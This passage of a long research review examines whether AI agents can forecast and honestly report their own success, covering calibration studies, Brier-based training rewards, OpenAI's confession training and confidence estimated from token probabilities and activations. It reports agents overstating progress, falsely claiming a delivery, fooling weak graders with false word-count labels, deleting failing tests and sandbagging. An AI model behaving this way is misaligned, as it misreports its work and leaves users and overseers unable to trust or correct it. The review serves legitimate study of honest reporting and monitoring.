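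In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight models that handle images and text carry out household tasks in a simulated home. Before starting, each agent forecast which of the task's requirements it would meet. While working, it updated this forecast, listed the requirements it had met so far, and judged whether its last action had made progress, changed nothing or caused a setback. At the end, it reported which requirements it had met. With each report, the agent stated how confident it was that the report was exactly right, so it could report failure with high confidence.

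The simulator sometimes made an action fail, or undid something the agents had already achieved, without returning an error message. The agents could usually see this in their next view of the room. Their forecasts of the final outcome became more accurate as the task went on. But they overestimated their current progress more in the later stages, often reported progress when nothing had changed, and missed setbacks. Their confidence still helped somewhat to distinguish correct reports from incorrect ones.

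A refund agent faces a similar problem when a bank returns a payment between two lookups. If the agent rates the refund's success from its memory of what it did, it will miss the returned payment.

### Asking the forecaster to look for bugs

A reviewer who is asked whether a patch is correct may mostly look for signs that it is. Kaddour and colleagues tried to counter this by telling the reviewer to search for edge cases, gaps and other ways the patch could fail before giving an estimate. In one task, an agent had to make a book catalogue return an extra identifier, and its patch failed. The ordinary reviewer saw a neat one-line change and estimated an 85% chance that it was correct. The reviewer told to look for bugs estimated 25%, because it noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out of the results.

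Across all tasks, the instruction reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of each review from $0.23 to $0.52, because the reviewer took about 23 steps instead of 13.

A forecaster can reduce its expected calibration error (ECE) by finding real problems in the bad patches or by lowering its estimates for all patches. When an agent is as overconfident as these were, subtracting 12 points from every estimate improves calibration but doesn't show which patches to distrust.

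The second explanation fits GPT-5.2-Codex. Its estimates fell by 11 points on patches that passed and by 12 on patches that failed, and its AUROC did not improve. Developers could make the same correction without the longer review. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the ordinary reviews, fitting an S-shaped curve from stated estimates to observed success rates. This reduced ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt.

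The error of 0.01 is less impressive than it looks. Kaddour and colleagues don't say whether they fitted the curve and tested it on the same tasks, and on 100 new tasks chance alone would usually produce a larger error. Platt scaling also can't improve the order of the estimates. With an AUROC of 0.58, most of the corrected estimates would probably lie close to the 35% pass rate and barely separate successes from failures, much like the estimates of the agent that writes "70%" for every refund.

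The other two models may have found real problems, since their estimates fell more on failed patches than on successful ones. Gemini's fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. With so few successes, neither model's difference is clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). A team could test the prompt on its own tasks by checking whether AUROC rises. If only ECE improves, recalibrating the cheaper review is the better choice.

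The best way to combine forecasts also depends on whether calibration or discrimination matters more. For GPT-5.2-Codex, taking the lower of the estimates made before and after the work gave an ECE of 0.32, compared with 0.42 for the later estimate alone. Taking the higher of the two raised AUROC to 0.68, the best in the study, but gave an ECE of 0.44. A team that recalibrates anyway would prefer the higher estimate, if the result holds up on more tasks.

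Asking several models did little to prevent wrong forecasts. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks (counting any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success), but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. With the bug-hunting prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

### Past failures and the decision to take a job

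An agent that could predict its failures could decline the tasks it was likely to get wrong. Barkan and colleagues first tested this ability on 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their probability of solving each task without attempting it, then attempted it separately. The researchers switched off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise work out the solution before giving its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

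In the next experiment, each model was offered nine coding contracts in a row. An accepted contract earned $1 if the model's code was correct and lost $1 if it was incorrect, which gave the model a reason to decline contracts it expected to fail. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It could see all its earlier contracts, with the results of those it had accepted, and was told to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Half of the contracts were tasks that every tested model had solved, and half were tasks that all of them had failed, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. This selection probably made the contracts easier to judge than ordinary work, which includes many borderline tasks.

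The models responded differently to their failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most contracts at first but only about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as at the start, and its profits stayed near zero. At the end of the sequence, all the models still predicted success more than half the time.

For most models, AUROC improved only slightly over the nine contracts, and for several of the smaller ones it fell. The models whose profits grew had mainly become more selective. Being selective can earn money even for a model that is only modestly able to tell successes from failures, because the contracts it declines are somewhat more likely to be ones it would fail. Showing an agent its past mistakes may therefore help it decide which jobs to take, but probably won't make its confidence reports much better at identifying failures.

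The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates. Barkan and colleagues found that they could predict almost all of the choices by assuming that each model accepted a contract when its stated chance of success was above a cutoff. A model that believes it has an 80% chance expects to gain 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60, so accepting makes sense. If its real chance is 50%, its estimate is wrong and it will earn nothing on average.

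The models' cutoffs were also cautious. Accepting every contract with more than a 50% chance of success would maximize average profit, but the models' cutoffs were generally higher. A cutoff of 70%, for example, means treating the loss of a dollar as about 2.3 times as bad as the gain of one is good, since 0.7 × 1 ≈ 0.3 × 2.33. This caution explains how a small drop in confidence could lead a model to decline many more contracts.

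The evidence for rationality has some weaknesses. Barkan and colleagues chose the cutoffs that best fitted each model's decisions, separately for each level of accumulated profit. For a model that accepts nearly everything, a very low cutoff will always fit well. Each model also gave its estimate and its decision in the same reply, so it may have made the decision match the estimate. Still, the result gives developers a reason to improve the estimates before improving how agents use them.

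### Newer models

Newer models have superseded all the models tested in the two studies. Nobody appears to have repeated either study on the leading coding models of late 2026, collecting success probabilities before, during and after the same runs. Recent experiments cover only parts of the question.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested forecasts that models made before starting work, when they had seen only the task description. It tested GLM-5.2, a strong model with publicly available weights, and two small models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands.

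| Model | Overestimate, easier benchmark | Overestimate, harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success. Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26. A shop that received both forecasts would need each model's track record to know that GLM-5.2's was about right and Qwen3.5-9B's was worthless. GLM-5.2's overestimates are much smaller than those in Kaddour's study, but it also succeeded far more often (73% of the time on the easier benchmark), which leaves less room for overconfidence.

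The best recent evidence on forecasts made after the work is done comes from agents that rebuilt programs without seeing the source code. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked each agent to score its own result from 0 to 100 and compared the score with the percentage of hidden tests that the program passed. The score is therefore a prediction of quality, not a probability of success. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol scored several of its programs in the mid-90s when they passed fewer than half of the tests.

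Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. It gave 86 to programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. So not all newer models are overconfident, although Opus 5 had little room to overrate most of its programs, because they passed 96.8% of the tests on average. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could both tell that they had done badly on the hardest case, rebuilding the PHP programming language, but they still guessed about 70 when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

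The newest models have been tested only on a yes-or-no version of the task. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models review finished code without telling them who had written it. Each faulty piece was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. Unlike the reviewers in Kaddour's study, these reviewers could write and run tests. They could accept the code, reject it or abstain, and overall they were right 53% of the time.

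Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It accepted 92% of the correct code but also 77% of the faulty code, so an acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 0.92 / 0.77, or 1.20. If half of all submissions were correct, an acceptance would raise the chance that a given submission was correct to only 55%. Its rejections were rarer and more informative, with a ratio of about 0.34, and would lower that chance to 25%. GPT-6 Astra was much stricter but no more useful. It accepted 42% of the correct code and 40% of the faulty code, a ratio of 1.03.

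These verdicts have an AUROC of 0.58 for Opus 5.5 and 0.51 for GPT-6 Astra. The figures are only loosely comparable with Kaddour's, because agents had already submitted every faulty piece as finished work, often after running their own tests, so obvious failures were rare. The yes-or-no verdicts may also have hidden some hesitation that probabilities would have shown. Still, there is no basis yet for assuming that newer models have solved the problem.

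### Whether models judge their own work more kindly

Each forecaster in Kaddour's study judged patches written by its own model, which might have inflated its estimates. To test this, Kaddour and colleagues had two of the models judge each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT-5.2-Codex's 91%.

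Both judges preferred GPT's patches, which also passed more often in the full study, so GPT's apparent favoritism toward its own work may have been partly justified. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that self-preference can't explain the overconfidence, since the estimates were too high in every combination. That seems right, but the test doesn't measure what happens when a model believes it produced the work itself, because the patch was always presented to the forecaster as another agent's work.

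*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) isolated that belief by showing a model a question and an answer, and varying only whether the answer appeared as the model's own earlier message or as part of the user's message. The model then reported its confidence that the answer was correct. This table gives the average rise in confidence when the answer appeared as the model's own.

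| Way of measuring confidence | Six open-weight models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" | 16 points | 8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| Seven worded levels | 27 points | 22 points |

The worded scale, which most resembles a belief grade, had the largest gap, though the gap's size depends partly on the equally spaced numbers the researchers assigned to the words. The questions were multiple-choice, and the models had to rate all four options, including ones they would never have picked. Open-weight models showed a smaller effect on tasks without listed options. On school mathematics problems, for example, it averaged 10 points for percentages and 14 for words.

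Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence, which reduced ECE. They don't report AUROC, so this may only lower the estimates, as the bug-hunting prompt did for GPT-5.2-Codex. None of their tasks involved tools. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) studied actions, including computer use and code, and found that models gave the most favorable ratings to what they had just done themselves.

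Hiding the author doesn't fully remove models' leniency toward their own work. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own faulty code but only 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected less of their own correct code, so the leniency applied to both correct and faulty work. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own faulty code and 75% of other models'. This may be because a model that misreads a request when writing code misreads it the same way when reviewing that code.

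A team can easily have a new instance grade each run and tell it that someone else did the work. This should remove some of the inflation, but probably not most of it, because Kaddour's forecasters worked under nearly these conditions and their estimates after the work were still 34 to 55 points too high. Using a different model as the reviewer might catch more of the misreadings that two instances of the same model would share, but it would also raise more false alarms. The three GPT models rejected 45% to 61% of the correct code that other models had written.

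## Training agents to report accurately

Developers can try to train an agent to write more accurate reports instead of correcting its inflated ones afterwards. They train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. What the agent learns to report therefore depends on what the grader checks.

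### How training can reward overstatement

Some graders check only the final state of the environment. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to deliver audio clips by an authorized route and report accurately on the delivery. In two attempts, the agent tried to send the clips to a download tray before it had permission, and the tool returned an error. The agent acknowledged the error in one attempt but claimed in the other that the clips were in the tray. In both attempts, it later obtained permission, delivered the clips to the right place, and earned the full reward. Many training methods compare several attempts at a task and reinforce those that score above the group's average, so they don't favor a truthful reply over a false one when both attempts get the same score.

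When a grader reads only the final message, one that admits to partial work may look worse than one that claims to have finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training may then penalize disclosure. For example, a grader might give 1 point for a finished task, 0.4 for an honest account of a half-finished one, and 0 for a false claim that it catches. An agent that has done half the work would then earn more on average by claiming to have finished if the grader catches fewer than 60% of false claims.

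The same paper points out that the problem can stay hidden during training. If the tasks take so little effort that the agent always does the work it reports, a reward for finishing and a reward for claiming to have finished produce the same behavior. The difference would appear only in later use, when the work takes more effort. The paper's explanations for overclaiming remain hypotheses.

One remedy is to let the grader compare the report with the record. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) includes a training task of this kind. The agent has to report test results honestly, and the easy way to look finished breaks a requirement that only the record reveals. An agent that runs out of time gets three more turns to write its report, so it can still say that the work is incomplete.

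### A Brier reward for single answers

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, worked on question answering, where the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" earns as little as a mistake, so the model does best by always guessing. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model also states a confidence q, and the reward includes a Brier penalty:

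reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. As with the Brier score alone, the model expects the most from stating its real belief.

Under this reward, a model gains nothing by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence, even though its confidence reports would be perfectly calibrated. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is zero for a deliberately wrong answer and increases with p.

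Some other strictly proper scores don't have this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and is reported at 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberate mistake reported at zero confidence would earn 0, so an agent trained with this reward could benefit from spoiling a difficult refund and reporting the failure accurately.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure.

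| Training | Correct answers | AUROC | ECE | ECE on six other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The figures for the right-or-wrong reward match those of a model that always states 100% confidence. Such a model is right in 63% of cases, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.37, and its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. RLCR removed almost all of this gap, while accuracy fell by about one point. In a similar experiment on mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

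RLCR still helped on question sets that the model had not trained on, but the ECE there was 0.21, which is a large error. A shop using an agent that was trained this way on other companies' tasks would still need to count the outcomes of its own refunds to check the agent's confidence reports.

Damani and colleagues also tried leaving the answering model unchanged and training a second model to predict whether the first one's answers were right. The method did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.66 and an ECE of 0.07, but less well on the other question sets, with an AUROC of 0.58 and an ECE of 0.24. It needs two large models instead of one.

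### Scoring each step against the outcome of the run

RLCR scores confidence in an answer that a grader can mark immediately. Agents are harder to score, because an action can look sensible and still belong to a run that fails twenty steps later. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara adapts the Brier reward to this case. The live version of the training works as follows:

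1. At each step, the agent writes an action and, on the next line, a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the whole attempt will succeed.
2. It attempts the same task six times. Each attempt ends in success (Y = 1) or failure (Y = 0).
3. Every step inherits the outcome of its attempt, and the training scores the step's confidence c against that outcome.
4. The training then reinforces steps in proportion to (Y − average Y) + (r − average r), where r is the step's reward and the averages are over the six attempts. The first part encourages success and the second encourages accurate confidence.

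In one version, the reward for a step is

r = [1 − (c − Y)²] + 0.1 × 4c(1 − c) + 0.2e.

The first term is the Brier reward. The second is largest at a confidence of 50% and discourages the agent from writing only 0 or 100. In the third, e is 1 if the agent wrote its confidence in the required format and 0 if it didn't. An agent that writes 80% during an attempt that fails earns 0.36 + 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.62 for that step. If it had written 20%, it would have earned 1.22.

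The second term also rewards the agent for slightly misstating its confidence. If the real chance of success is p, the agent maximizes its expected reward by stating (p + 0.2)/1.4, so an agent with a 5% chance would report 18%. After live training with this reward, the agent's average confidence was 16%, although only about 5% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. The reward therefore probably explains much of the remaining calibration error.

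### What the agent learned

Hathidara used Qwen2.5-7B in three text environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), adventure games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The first experiments used recordings of the untrained model attempting each game once. The agent read each attempt up to a certain step, then wrote an action and a confidence level. It earned part of its reward for repeating the recorded action and part for matching its confidence to the recorded outcome, so its own actions never affected the outcome.

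The table gives AUROC over individual steps from recordings the agent had not trained on. The third column of figures is for a predictor that used only how far into the attempt the step was and how much text the model had written. The last column gives the trained agent's AUROC after Hathidara removed the part of its confidence that position and length could explain.

| Environment | Before training | After training | Position and length alone | After training, adjusted |
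|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

In ALFWorld and TextWorld, position and length predicted success better than the trained agent did. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so a late step usually belongs to a failure, and a program could learn this pattern without any report from the agent. Training did add some further information, since the same adjustment left the untrained agent's confidence close to chance in all three environments (last column).

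Part of the gain also came from teaching the agent to write a number at all. The untrained model often left it out, and Hathidara counted a missing number as 50%. When the untrained model did give one, its AUROC was already 0.61 in ALFWorld and 0.62 in TextWorld. This comparison isn't possible for WebShop, and the 0.850 there is uncertain because it is based on roughly 20 steps from successful attempts.

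The exact formula for rewarding confidence reports seems to matter little for how well they distinguish successes from failures. On WebShop, six different formulas gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, while training without a confidence reward gave 0.56. One of the six used the plain distance between confidence and outcome, which rewards exaggeration, but AUROC doesn't measure exaggeration.

In live training, the agent learned from its own attempts at household tasks. It succeeded about 20% of the time both before and after training. With four versions of the reward, expected calibration error (ECE) over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12.

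The agent could have achieved that drop just by learning the base rate. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and an agent that wrote 5% at every step would have had an ECE near zero. The Brier scores for the first three steps of each attempt show that the agent knew little beyond the base rate. They improved from 0.23 to between 0.14 and 0.16, but always stating the 20% success rate for those steps would have given 0.16.

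Confidence reports became modestly better at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones. In the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for an agent that Hathidara trained only to use the right format. Among the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Hathidara then separated the ability to recognize hard tasks from the ability to recognize which of several attempts at one task is going badly, since AUROC combines the two. Training mainly improved recognition of hard tasks. Even on the first step, before the agent had seen any result, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Between attempts at the same task, AUROC was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 afterwards, and none of the four versions met Hathidara's preset criterion for success. Few tasks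 had both successful and failed attempts, so this comparison could have missed a small improvement.

For a refund agent, this would mean learning that refunds by the slower payment method often fail, without learning to tell which of two such refunds has failed. The shop could find that pattern in its own records, but it most needs a success report to show whether a particular refund failed.

Results elsewhere are less clear. After live training on TextWorld, the agent became somewhat better at distinguishing attempts at the same game in the first few steps, but Hathidara couldn't establish that the confidence reward was responsible. In live WebShop runs, the agent succeeded less than 2% of the time, too rarely to assess its confidence. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on the household tasks raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.73, a gain that could be due to chance. In all of these experiments,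 the agent gave its confidence before seeing the action's result, so they don't test reports written after the agent reads back a record.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to produce a second output, called a confession, on request after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists every explicit or implied instruction the answer should have followed, judges whether the answer complied with each one, and notes uncertainties and difficult judgment calls.

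The format in the research paper's appendix uses ordinal scales. The model grades its compliance with each instruction as full, partial or none, and grades the whole answer from 1 to 7, where 4 or higher is a pass.

One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a letter from a chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. In the confession, it reported that it had fully complied with the instruction to describe the sport but had not complied with the word counts.

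During training, a separate judge model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. If a model cheats on a test and admits it, it keeps any reward the cheating earned and gets another for the admission. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, the researchers trained on confessions 25% of the time and kept those examples separate from those used to train the main answers. The newsletter warns that confessions could lose their value if developers used them to train away the behavior that models confess to. A shop that penalized an agent for each refund it admitted to mishandling would run the same risk.

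The judge can't always verify whether the model followed its instructions, so a model could try to fool it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty should usually be the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a fake solution. Cheating then has the higher expected reward for the main answer. A lie in the confession might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but the model can instead show how it cheated. If the judge accepts such admissions more than 50% of the time, admitting the cheating has a higher expected reward than lying about it.

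OpenAI tested this on tasks like the chef's letter by training a model with a weak judge for both its answers and its confessions. The judge was bad at counting words, and the model learned to fool it with false labels. As training went on, the judge caught fewer failures in the main answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and eventually the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had not complied. This is good evidence for the argument in one favorable setting, where a false label is easy to admit to and the admission is easy to check. A confession is much harder to check when the judge would need to know whether a bank paid a customer.

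### How often confessions are right

GPT-5 Thinking broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases across OpenAI's tests. This figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it depends partly on how often the model misbehaves. For example, a model that broke instructions 5% of the time and confessed to half of its violations would score 2.5%. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, GPT-5 Thinking confessed to its misbehavior at least half of the time in 11 of 12 tests, so it may still have left many violations unconfessed in some of them.

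The same article gives more detail for five tests of hallucination, meaning invented facts.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These shares add up to 95.3%, and the article doesn't explain the rest, so anything calculated from them is approximate. The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed in about 21% of the cases without a hallucination. A confession has a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. The absence of a confession has a ratio of about 0.09, which is stronger evidence than the lowest grade from the shop's invented agent. In these tests, about 6% of the answers without a confession contained a hallucination, compared with 44% of all answers.

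In these results, the confession counts only as a yes or a no. Neither of OpenAI's posts compares how often answers graded 7 and answers graded 5 complied, so readers can't tell how much the extra levels add.

Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often stated that it had failed to follow an instruction, whereas before training it had often said it was unsure. On a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), the trained model appeared to do worse, mostly because it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to avoid a restriction.

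This improvement may have more to do with thoroughness than with honesty. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without special training, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions among the untrained model's failures to confess either. The distinction matters more to someone worried about deceptive models than to a company that wants accurate reports.

### Mistakes the model doesn't know about

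OpenAI reports that almost all of the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realized it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues likewise found that models fail to confess more often when they are confused than when they misbehave intentionally. A model that takes a shortcut intentionally has something specific to report, unlike one that hasn't noticed its mistake.

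This seriously limits success reports. A refund agent trained this way might readily report that it skipped the read-back, but if it had misread the order number and refunded the wrong customer, it would probably report full compliance.

A small reproduction with Qwen3-8B suggests a partial remedy. On the word-count task, confessions became more honest over 100 steps of training. In related tests on untrained models, making the model number every word before confessing removed most of the false reports, which had apparently come from a failure to count rather than from dishonesty. The equivalent for a refund agent would be having to look up the order again before filling in the report. Confessions also stayed honest when instructions pressured the model to look good, but an explicit order to claim full compliance cut honest confessions to about 3% of the cases in which it had failed. The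 experiment had to prompt the model to give false labels, so it tests only part of OpenAI's argument.

A confession can also miss an instruction if the model doesn't list it. Barak and colleagues note that a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering, can reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. Giving a monitoring program confessions alongside the chain of thought, or instead of it, improved the results in some tests, but in many, a monitor with confessions did worse than one with the chain of thought. The tests mostly checked whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, which the confessions were not meant to report.

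*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of additional weights that stays switched off while the main model works. Training the adapter therefore can't change how the model does its tasks. Confession training could in theory make the model worse at them, because it changes the weights that also produce the main answer. The same paper describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also became more willing to admit to hidden objectives.

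### Forecasts and confessions compared

| | Outcome-based training | Confessions |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reports | Chance that the attempt will succeed | Whether it followed each instruction |
| When | With each action | After the answer, on request |
| What the training scores it against | The recorded outcome | A judge model's assessment |
| Scale | 0 to 100 | Full, partial or none; 1 to 7 overall |

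The two methods correct different mistakes. Outcome-based training penalizes an agent for reporting high confidence in a refund that failed, even if the agent believed the refund had gone through. Over many cases, the agent can learn that such beliefs are often wrong. Confession training can't teach this when the judge shares the agent's misunderstanding. But if an agent deletes a failing test and then passes the rest, the environment may count that as a success. Outcome-based training would then reward the agent for stating high confidence, while an honest confession would mention the deleted test.

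Scoring confidence against outcomes requires an environment that can establish whether each attempt succeeded, which may take weeks for refunds. Judging a confession doesn't require outcome labels, so OpenAI could add confessions to any of its training tasks.

A shop could put a trained forecast in the belief field of a success report and use a confession in another field to list the checks the agent skipped. Damani and colleagues trained only numerical confidence, as did Hathidara, but a developer could train a worded belief grade in the same way by scoring the probability published for that grade.

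### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published norms that bear on how their models report their work. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. One of its five values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In a success report, that covers both the evidence and the agent's belief about whether it succeeded. Under a new section on human oversight, models should make errors and risks visible and not evade monitoring or correction, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

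These requirements are probably not a sharp change of direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A difficult case for reporting would be a user asking for a one-word answer on whether a refund succeeded, when the payment service has accepted the refund but not yet paid it.

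Anthropic's constitution for Claude, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, makes honesty part of being "broadly ethical". Its standards for Claude's work, drawn from good professional work, include honesty about what Claude did and didn't do, how confident it is in its conclusions, and any mistakes it made.

OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", its written norms for model behavior. In tests against an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI measured overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover many kinds of behavior, from tone to safety, so a shop can't use them to estimate how often an agent is right when it reports that a refund went through.

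## Confidence computed from the run instead of asked for

A shop that uses a commercial model usually can't retrain its agent to report more accurately, but it may be able to calculate a chance of success from signals the model produces as it works. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each token it could write next. If an agent enters order number 1182 and its model gave the last digit a probability of only 0.55, the agent came close to entering a different order number, whatever grade it later reports.

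Tokens can also be improbable for harmless reasons. For example, a model may split its probability between "refund" and "payment" in a sentence where either word would do. The methods below therefore use past runs with known outcomes to learn which patterns of low token probability tend to precede failure.

### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) proposes Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which summarizes the token probabilities of a whole run in 48 numerical features.

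| Family | Features | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | How confidence changes during the run | Confidence in the last step minus confidence in the first |
| Position | 14 | The first and last steps | Average token confidence in the last step |
| Stability | 10 | How much confidence fluctuates | Average spread of token confidence within a step |
| Structure | 5 | The length of the run and its steps | Number of steps |

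A logistic model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total, z, into a probability of success, 1/(1 + e^−z). A total of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%. Training picks the weights that best fit the known outcomes. One version of HTC keeps all 48 features, while a reduced version drops those that help little and keeps an average of 5 to 23, depending on the benchmark. Zhang, Xiong and Wu chose a simple model because labeled runs are expensive. When trained on 100 to 400 runs, it made smaller errors than neural networks, and its results varied less.

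They tested HTC on eight benchmarks, with up to 500 tasks from each. The agents answered questions using tools such as web search and Python code, so success meant giving a correct answer rather than changing a record. The table compares the reduced version with the agent's stated confidence and the average token confidence in the last step, after the researchers recalibrated it.

| Benchmark | Stated: ECE | Stated: AUROC | Last step: ECE | Last step: AUROC | HTC: ECE | HTC: AUROC |
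|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.64 |

The ECE comparison unfairly favors HTC, because HTC was fitted to labeled runs and nobody recalibrated the agent's stated confidence. AUROC doesn't have this problem, and HTC's gain on it is useful on the first two benchmarks and small on HLE. In one HLE run, the agent miscalculated the pitch of the last note of a folk song. Its last-step confidence was 97%, while HTC gave the run a 5% chance of success. The 5% is less impressive than it looks, because the agent failed most HLE questions, and a method fitted to that benchmark would give most runs a low figure.

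Part of HTC's information is the length of the run. On 3,446 runs pooled from seven benchmarks, the five structure features alone had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.84 for all 48. Hathidara's results showed a similar effect of position and length. The pooled 0.84 is also higher than the reduced version's best AUROC on any one of the seven benchmarks, which was 0.82, probably because telling hard benchmarks from easy ones raises a pooled AUROC.

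### Predicting success from activations

Before a model writes a token, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested two ways of predicting success from these activations.

Latent Trajectory Dynamics (LTD) measures how the activations change during a run by comparing them at points such as the end of the agent's reasoning, the end of its action and the arrival of the result. One measure is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations, which is zero when both point in the same direction. LTD summarizes the changes in 28 features and feeds them to a logistic model.

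The Action Representation Probe (ARP) takes the model's final-layer activations at the end of each action, just before the action runs, and averages them over the run. It then compresses the average to 64 numbers, which a logistic model turns into a probability. ARP normally skips the final "submit" command so that it can't learn a shortcut from the way the agent ends a run.

The agents ran on three small coding models and had up to ten turns per task. They used shell commands in Bash (200 tasks), queried databases in SQL (1,014) and wrote functions in Python (971). Programs checked the results. The baselines were HTC and the average token probability, both fitted to the same runs as the new methods. The last four columns give AUROC.

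| Model | Environment | Tasks solved | Token probability | HTC | LTD | ARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Bash | 34% | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
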